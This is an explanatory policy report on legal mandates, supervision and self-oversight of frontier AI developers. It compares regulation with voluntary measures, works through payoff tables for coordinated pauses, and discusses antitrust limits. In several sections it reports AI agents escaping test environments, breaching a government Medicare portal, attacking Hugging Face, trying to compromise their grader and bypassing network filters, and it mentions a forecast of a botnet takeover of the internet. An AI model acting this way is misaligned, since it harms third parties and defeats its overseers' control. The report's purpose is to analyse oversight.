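# Legal mandates and powers for AI safety oversight bodies

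## What an AI safety oversight body is for

An AI safety oversight body is an outside organisation that checks how frontier developers handle the dangers of their most capable AI systems. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Some oversight bodies can give these companies orders. Others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can only ask for cooperation. The British government founded AISI in 2023 to test models and study their risks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Such incidents made the legal position of oversight bodies a pressing political question.

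The argument for public powers predates the incidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made it early and in detail. Its twenty-four authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and several AI companies, and they identified three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can arise in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread, through theft, imitation or open release, to people who could never have built them. The authors proposed a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. They did not think the models of 2023 were yet this dangerous, but they wanted governments to have these measures ready.

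### Mandate, power and duty

A mandate sets out in statute what a body must pursue, whom it oversees, and within what limits. A power is a legal ability to change what a developer must do, for example by ordering it to hand over documents or suspend a model. If a statute only directed an agency to protect the public from catastrophic AI risks, the agency would have a mandate but no powers, and a developer could ignore its requests without breaking the law. If an agency had powers but no clear mandate, and could demand any document from anyone for no stated purpose, developers would have to guess what it wanted and judges would have little to measure its conduct against.

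A regulator can also hold a power without having to use it. If a statute says the regulator "may" act, it can decide whether and when to do so, whereas "must" imposes a duty. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft US bill that the developer Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but on this description it would have no duty to act on the warning.

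Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, points out that this kind of discretion lets officials begin with informal guidance and escalate only if they need to, which gives companies a motive to be forthcoming, but he concedes that it can also produce arbitrary or biased decisions. In October 2026, the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) raised a similar worry in a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. A duty to act guards against a regulator that is too timid or too close to the industry, but it can also force officials to act in cases that lawmakers misjudged.

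### Institute and regulator

AISI tests models with developers' permission. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a new model before release or hears about incidents. They added that it does not guarantee any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

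In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had failed to get access to some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. A Commons committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused, and publicity was almost the only penalty available.

The House of Commons select committee of 2026 preferred to divide responsibilities rather than give AISI powers of its own. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Australia's government announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And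 Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce obligations on frontier developers, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the expertise.

Keeping testing separate from enforcement is plausibly useful, since engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine their employer. But the regulator must then either rely on findings that its own staff did not produce or hire a second set of testers.

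### Rule-making and supervision

Rule-making sets general requirements in advance for every firm inside the perimeter, the legal test for which firms, models and activities a regime covers. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, works this way. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*).

Supervision means monitoring a specific firm closely and continuously. Wills traces it to banking, where officials read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and look at new products before they reach the market. They can do this without suspecting a breach, and they can require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

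Under his version for AI, companies would have to submit to supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would request more information when a report raised concern. Early on, supervisors might do little more than pass good practice from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about abilities that a developer had found in a model but not announced, and about how the company used its own models internally. A rule that applied only from public release would not give them this information.

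How much lawmakers should rely on written rules or on supervision depends on how much they know. Under a written rule, firms are treated alike and know what compliance means, but someone has to know what to write. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the field had no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods for turning safety standards into tests. Supervision lets a government build that knowledge before it commits to a rule. Wills' own list of supervision's drawbacks includes companies being unable to tell how to comply and officials becoming a target for hackers because they have access to trade secrets.

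### One sound bank, one sound system

Bank regulators distinguish microprudential policy, which concerns individual institutions, from macroprudential policy, which concerns the whole financial system or significant parts of it (ECB, *A quick guide to macroprudential policies*, 2017). The contrast goes back at least to *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), a speech Crockett gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements. Borio's *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003) sets out the comparison at length. The idea did not become common policy until the global financial crisis. According to the IMF's *Macroprudential Policy*, policymakers had unwittingly let risks to the system grow unchecked because they mainly watched individual firms.

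Careful firms can add up to a fragile system. If prices fall and every bank sells assets to protect itself, each sale is prudent, but together the sales push prices down further and leave all the banks weaker. Economists call the mistake of reasoning from the part to the whole a fallacy of composition. As Borio explained, each firm may see asset prices as given, although its own decisions and those of its peers help to produce them.

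Stabilising oversight applies the system-wide aim to AI by trying to keep one firm's error, failure or haste from causing harm across the industry or society. The World Economic Forum's *Macro vs microeconomic policy* (2015) describes firm-level regulation as essentially retributive, focused on sanctioning conduct, and system-level policy as more supportive. An AI body with a stabilising mandate might therefore need tools to keep operations running as well as to punish misconduct.

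The analogy with banking is imperfect because a banking crisis often does much of its damage by spreading from firm to firm through loans and asset prices, whereas a sufficiently dangerous AI model from one company could harm the public directly, even if every rival were well run. Stabilising oversight of AI therefore has to include close inspection of individual firms, which in banking would count as microprudential supervision.

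### Where AI development could need stabilising

The most familiar danger is a hazardous model at one firm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*), through an email to a public mailbox (cash.ch, *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*). The direct damage seems to have been small. A legal duty to report incidents would address the three-month delay, but it would not have kept the agent out. To prevent such breaches, an oversight body needs access to models before and during use and, in the worst case, the power to issue a stop order, which is a binding order to pause training, delay release, or suspend or withdraw a model.

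Competitive pressure is a different problem because it can arise even when every firm means well. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the public gains little if the rival's model is equally risky. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees told the Commons committee about commercial pressures in the industry, and the evidence also showed that developers applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they met them. This does not prove that any company released a model it believed unsafe, but it does show why one firm's promise is a poor guide to how the others will behave. A common requirement, imposed through mandatory standards or a licence, would bind all the competitors at once, so that caution no longer puts a firm behind. Such a requirement is hard to apply to every competitor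 because most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the jurisdiction of a British or Australian regulator unless those firms want to do business in the regulator's country.

Another concern is the disorderly failure of a developer. How such a collapse would unfold is largely conjecture, so the reasoning here relies mainly on a comparison with banking. A company might run out of cash while hospitals and public agencies still relied on its models. Security staff might leave, and creditors might try to sell the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, to the highest bidder. The Toronto Centre's *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy* treats a financial failure as a systemic concern only if it has a significant negative impact on the real economy. By that standard, most AI start-ups could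 go through ordinary bankruptcy. For a developer that others cannot quickly replace, the tool would be resolution, a legal procedure that winds down or transfers a failing firm while its essential services continue. Some would add a backstop, a public commitment to bear or contain losses that private parties cannot, possibly based on central-bank lending.

Dependence on the same few models could spread harm even if no developer failed. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies offer their models through general-purpose channels, so the same model can end up in many products, some of them in safety-critical sectors. A flaw in the model would reach all of those users at once. Banking has a close parallel in what VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now* calls common exposures, the shared holdings that explain why institutions can fail together. A hospital cannot see this risk from its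 own contracts, and a developer sees only its own customers, so a public body would need the power to collect information from both developers and large users, and perhaps to require fallback arrangements. Dependence also complicates the stop order, because a regulator does more damage by switching off a model when more services run on it.

### Whether only statute will do

Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to be enough. They compared two stronger arrangements. A supervisory authority could penalise developers after they broke the standards, or a government could require a licence before wide release and possibly before development. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the paper by Anderljung, Schuett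 and Trager, calls suspicion about those ties healthy. The MPs of 2026 added the democratic argument that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

Opponents of new powers can point to several alternatives. One is to rely on voluntary measures, which the US administration has largely favoured, because developers know their systems best and can change a safeguard quickly. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes without any official having to predict that harm. Insurers can charge careless firms more. Existing regulators already understand medicine or finance, and in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that this sector-by-sector approach was right. New powers also have drawbacks. Wills lists capture (a regulator's drift towards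 serving the firms it oversees) and the obstruction of useful inventions.

Each alternative works better against some dangers than others. Liability suits harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to compensate, but Wills doubts that it handles society-wide risks well. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether liability could replace regulation in some contexts. Insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and catastrophes provide little. Existing regulators are a good option where a model is already in use in a clinic or a bank. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single AI body for every sector could lack specialist knowledge. Their objection was to a regulator of all AI uses, and it applies much less to a body that oversees only frontier developers, since a training run belongs to no sector.

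By late 2026, several governments had passed or were preparing AI legislation. California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), while proposals in the US Congress had yet to pass. Australia's government was drafting legislation and expected to introduce a bill early in 2027 (Mayger, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026). Britain's direction was less clear. In January, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that promised rules for the most powerful models had stalled and that companies were in a state of flux (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The October clause on inspecting AI companies suggested a move towards legislation. Yet when Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned MPs at the end of November that humans must keep control of AI, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's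 help with testing (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

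## How far developers can oversee themselves

Burnham's appeal is an example of informal oversight, meaning any check on a developer that depends on the developer's consent rather than on law. A company may write its own safety framework, which sets out the safeguards it will add as its models grow more capable. It may stage a release by giving a model to a few chosen users before everyone else. It may also invite outside evaluators, exchange pledges with rivals, or sign a legally unenforceable agreement with a government. Industry bodies that a public agency supervises do not count as informal, since their members can face penalties for breaking the rules.

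Frontier developers tried all of these in 2026, so there is a fair amount of evidence. Five questions help in judging it. Do outsiders learn what they need to know? Does the arrangement cover companies that refuse to join? Can a company make commitments that it cannot later drop? Do the people doing the checking profit from a particular answer? Can those affected by a decision appeal it?

### Restraint by a single company

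In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. No law required this. The company acted at once on a hazard that outsiders could not yet have assessed, which is informal oversight at its best. But Anthropic also decided whose systems would get early protection, and organisations it left out had no right to have that choice reviewed. A government restriction, such as the one the United States placed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at least comes from officials who answer to elected politicians.

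In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, but he still wanted them to do more instead of relying on private restraint alone. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he cited Mythos Preview as evidence that transparency laws were no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks.

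It is hard for a company to bind itself with a safety framework that it can later change. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to introduce extra safeguards as its models reach certain thresholds. The policy also used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may give up its lead to a careless one. But a promise that a developer can withdraw once it becomes burdensome is weakest when the public most needs its protection.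 A legislature can also repeal a statute, but it has to do so in public and by a vote.

Even when a developer leaves its safety policy unchanged, it still decides how to interpret it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to examine the claim. After 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

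According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The range is too wide to settle the question, and the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Still, the company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, even though it would face the consequences of having done so.

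### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

A much harsher test of self-oversight came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal research model, escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share models and data. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them.

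Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that the attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from an interested party, and nobody can check it yet. He also admitted that similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

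Withholding potentially unsafe AI from the public, a common idea of corporate responsibility, would not have protected Hugging Face. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, similarly suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Most of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI was still testing internally, so customers had no chance to notice a fault and take their business elsewhere.

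OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for success, and by holding back work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

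These pauses count in favour of informal oversight, because the companies acted within weeks, when a legislature would barely have had time to schedule a hearing. But OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when the danger had passed, and no outsider could have made it wait longer. Hugging Face, which had been the target, could sue for damages but had no procedure for contesting the restart.

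Anthropic announced a more deliberate delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented it as one of several steps the company was taking before any law required them. Mathur gives the details in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic put off pre-training, usually the first stage in building a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect the weights from theft. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay.

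The company also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, which gives some idea of how far he thinks a developer can go alone.

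Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's recently listed shares were up 8 per cent after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times, though one day's trading proves little. Competitors are a bigger difficulty than investors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If the count is right, it shows that Anthropic's caution did not bind Google, though not that Google was careless.

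### Evaluators by invitation

Outsiders need inside information to judge how cautious a company is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* observes that most of what the public knows about the risks comes from the companies themselves. Invited evaluators are meant to fix this, and METR has been unusually frank about how much they can do.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but each could remove private information about itself and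 could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It could not have done the work without good working relationships with them. Readers of the report therefore learn a lot about the industry but little about which company is the least safe.

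Amodei's September essay went further and promised embedded evaluators, outside staff with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) took this pledge more seriously than the rest of the essay because admitting outsiders costs money and puts confidential information at risk, so a company would be unlikely to offer it insincerely. Amodei's other proposals would also bind his competitors, so he gives up much less by supporting them.

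Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

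An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which may make it reluctant to embarrass a leading supplier.

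METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Its critics point instead to personal connections. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. This connection makes METR's findings easier to dismiss, which is a problem even if they are right. It does not show that they are wrong, and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was accelerating was unflattering to the company.

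Access has also turned out to be narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that they have not delivered all the access they promised. The 11-week review at Anthropic was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, but it illustrates the problem. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic may have had good commercial grounds for each deletion, but the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion and cannot ask anyone to reconsider the deletions.

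### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them again, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

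Companies that had not joined Amodei's call, including Meta and Nvidia, also signed the Accord, and all signatories made the same four commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. A signatory that neglects its audits breaks no new law, and people harmed as a result cannot rely on the Accord in court. Companies that did not sign have made no commitments under it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and the results may be impossible to compare. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

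That is a little harsh, because external audit and board oversight are ordinary parts of financial regulation, and companies that set them up now will find a later law easier to obey. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until that happens, a company can formally follow the Accord while choosing a lenient auditor.

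### Two developers and a pause

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down without slowing down itself. A simplified example shows why. Two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent how much each developer values an outcome, counting both profit and safety.

| What happens | A's payoff with no sanction | A's payoff with a sanction of 2 on racing |
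|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B pauses | 4 | 2 |
| A pauses, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 |

Without a sanction, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

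Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that races. If B pauses, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Pausing is now better in both cases, so each developer can pause without trusting the other.

A penalty deters racing only if the regulator catches enough violations. Racing gains a developer one extra point in either case, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. If the penalty is 2 and the regulator catches 40 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is only 0.8, and racing is still the better choice. The regulator would need to catch more than half. Heavy fines are therefore a poor substitute for good information about what developers are doing.

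The payoffs in the example are assumptions, and much of the disagreement about self-regulation is about them. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if their models frightened them. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he thought the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and would lose customers if their models behaved unpredictably. He believed, in other words, that courts and customers already impose the sanction in the example. They might for visible products, but the Hugging Face attack did so little economic damage that any compensation would probably have been small compared with the danger it revealed.

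Amodei has long held that one company's example can also change the payoffs. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better recruits, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. Suppose this raises the reward for pausing alone from 0 to 2. A developer would then pause when its rival raced, since 2 is better than 1, but it would still race when its rival paused, since 4 is better than 3. The likely result is one careful company and one careless one, which is better than two careless ones but still leaves the public exposed to the careless company.

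If racing alone were worth only 2, perhaps because both developers feared an accident, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and race if it did not. No penalty would be necessary, and embedded evaluators could be enough if each developer believed what the other's evaluators reported.

### Repeated choices and foreign rivals

Real developers make this choice repeatedly, which can support cooperation without a regulator. Suppose each developer pauses until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that breaks this truce gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the truce is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when *d* is one third or more. Most companies value next year at more than a third of this year,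 so on these numbers a truce looks feasible.

But the calculation assumes that each developer can see what the other did and that there will always be another round, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering questions about recipes. And if a developer could gain a permanent lead from one undetected sprint, for example through recursive self-improvement, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short sprint might matter.

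Foreign developers create a different difficulty. Suppose B is in another country, so the sanction applies only to A. A pauses and gets 0, while B races and gets 4. Without the sanction, both would have raced and got 1 each. A has a real grievance, and whether the public is safer depends on how careful B is and how far behind it started.

The New Indian Express article summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models this kind of race between a leader and a laggard. The model's outcomes depend on the gap between the two, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In one outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips out of China so that the laggard cannot sprint. According to the article, Subversion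 ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more. Cutting its chip supply does not have that effect, which would be a reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing.

Early reactions were discouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The American lead does leave some room for caution, however. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If he is right, a six-week pause or a single 90-day wait would use up only part of the lead, though a wait after every new model could use up more.

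### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Even if both developers prefer a joint pause, competition law makes it risky to sign a contract for one. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

Judges would be suspicious of a joint pause because both developers gain from it. In the example, it raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3. Two steelmakers who agreed to cut production would also both gain, and their customers would pay higher prices. The developers would argue that their gain came from avoiding an accident, but they would have to persuade a court after the fact, possibly in a case brought by a private plaintiff. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial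 protection.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sacks replied that nobody needs a waiver to slow down alone. He is legally right, since a truly independent decision involves no agreement, but a developer that slows down alone is still at a disadvantage against rivals that don't.

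*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes four ways to arrange a pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Developers could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree to stop together, or hire a single auditor and all stop when any one model fails. The law could also require them to test and stop. Public pressure raises little antitrust risk as long as each company decides for itself. A collective agreement raises a great deal of antitrust risk, and hiring a common auditor would not remove it, because the companies would still have agreed to hold back together. When a statute orders the pause, each company stops because the law requires it to and does not need its competitors' consent.

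A legislature could also permit talks between companies without ordering a pause, but it would need to draw the permission narrowly. Companies discussing how long to test a model could easily move on to when to launch it and what to charge, which would hurt smaller firms excluded from the talks. Requiring an official to attend and publishing any agreed standard would reduce this risk. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet and set common standards, but because it is not a statute, it cannot exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act.

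### The case for leaving more to developers

Developers know their own systems best, as opponents of new powers argue. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a government inspector would be unlikely to do the same. But METR's work suggests that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company gives them access. Much of the gap in knowledge comes from a lack of access, which the law can change.

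Speed is a better argument for self-oversight. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait without a vote in Congress, and private leaders have sometimes acted before governments could, as the banker J. P. Morgan did when he organised rescue loans in the panic of 1907. Amodei wrote that "passing laws can take time" and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a company can abandon a safeguard as quickly as it adopted it, and Anthropic also needed no vote in Congress to drop its pause pledge.

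Others doubt that politics would produce good rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control the off switch. He also expected the largest companies to write rules that only they could afford to follow. The economist George Stigler argued long ago, more generally, that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. A government that sees AI as a race may also use new powers to speed companies up.

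Developers can also treat legal duties as paperwork. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as the document it works from. If so, outsiders may learn more from a voluntary document than from a compulsory one. That would be a reason to keep both, and to have someone independent check the compulsory one.

Amodei accepted part of this criticism but still supported legislation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and argued that a single careless developer could endanger the public even if most others behaved well. He has an interest in rules that bind his competitors, so his support for them is weak evidence that they would work. His reasoning holds up without his endorsement, though, because good intentions at some companies don't restrain the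 others. A statute can also guard against bad officials by limiting their powers and letting companies challenge orders in court, whereas people who object to a developer's decision to go ahead have no comparable way to challenge it.

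## The mandate: what the law tells the body to do and to whom

The mandate is the first limit on officials. Lawmakers have to decide the body's goal, which companies it oversees, how much risk it should tolerate, when in a model's life oversight begins, and who may change these decisions as the technology changes.

### Objectives and their order

A mandate normally has a primary objective, which for a frontier AI body would be to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. Lawmakers often add secondary objectives such as growth or competition, and how the law ranks the objectives then matters as much as which ones it includes. British banking law ranks them clearly. The Prudential Regulation Authority must above all keep banks safe and sound. It must also support competition and, since 2023, economic growth, but only so far as it reasonably can while pursuing its primary objective.

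The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, gives the federal AI testing centre five purposes but sets no order of priority among them. Continued American leadership is listed first, and measuring and mitigating national security risks is listed fourth. If the centre found that the best American model could help someone make a pathogen, just as a Chinese rival was about to launch, officials could cite the statute to justify either publishing the finding at once or withholding it.

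### How much risk is acceptable

The same draft tries to define acceptable risk, which most AI proposals avoid. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control.

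Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200. The expected loss is $100 million at a chance of 1 in 10,000, so the model passes, but $20 billion at 1 in 50, so it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so whoever supplies the estimate effectively decides whether the model passes. Under the draft, licensed private auditors would do much of the estimating.

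Weighing benefits against risks also means that large enough profits from a model can justify almost any danger, even though members of the public bear part of the risk and may get little of the benefit. The law could instead cap the risk at a level that no benefit can override. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as about the highest risk that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public.

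Proposals differ on who should set the level. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the regulator set it within limits. Congress would list five kinds of risk, and the regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. A review of the standards could not reduce the public's safety margin.

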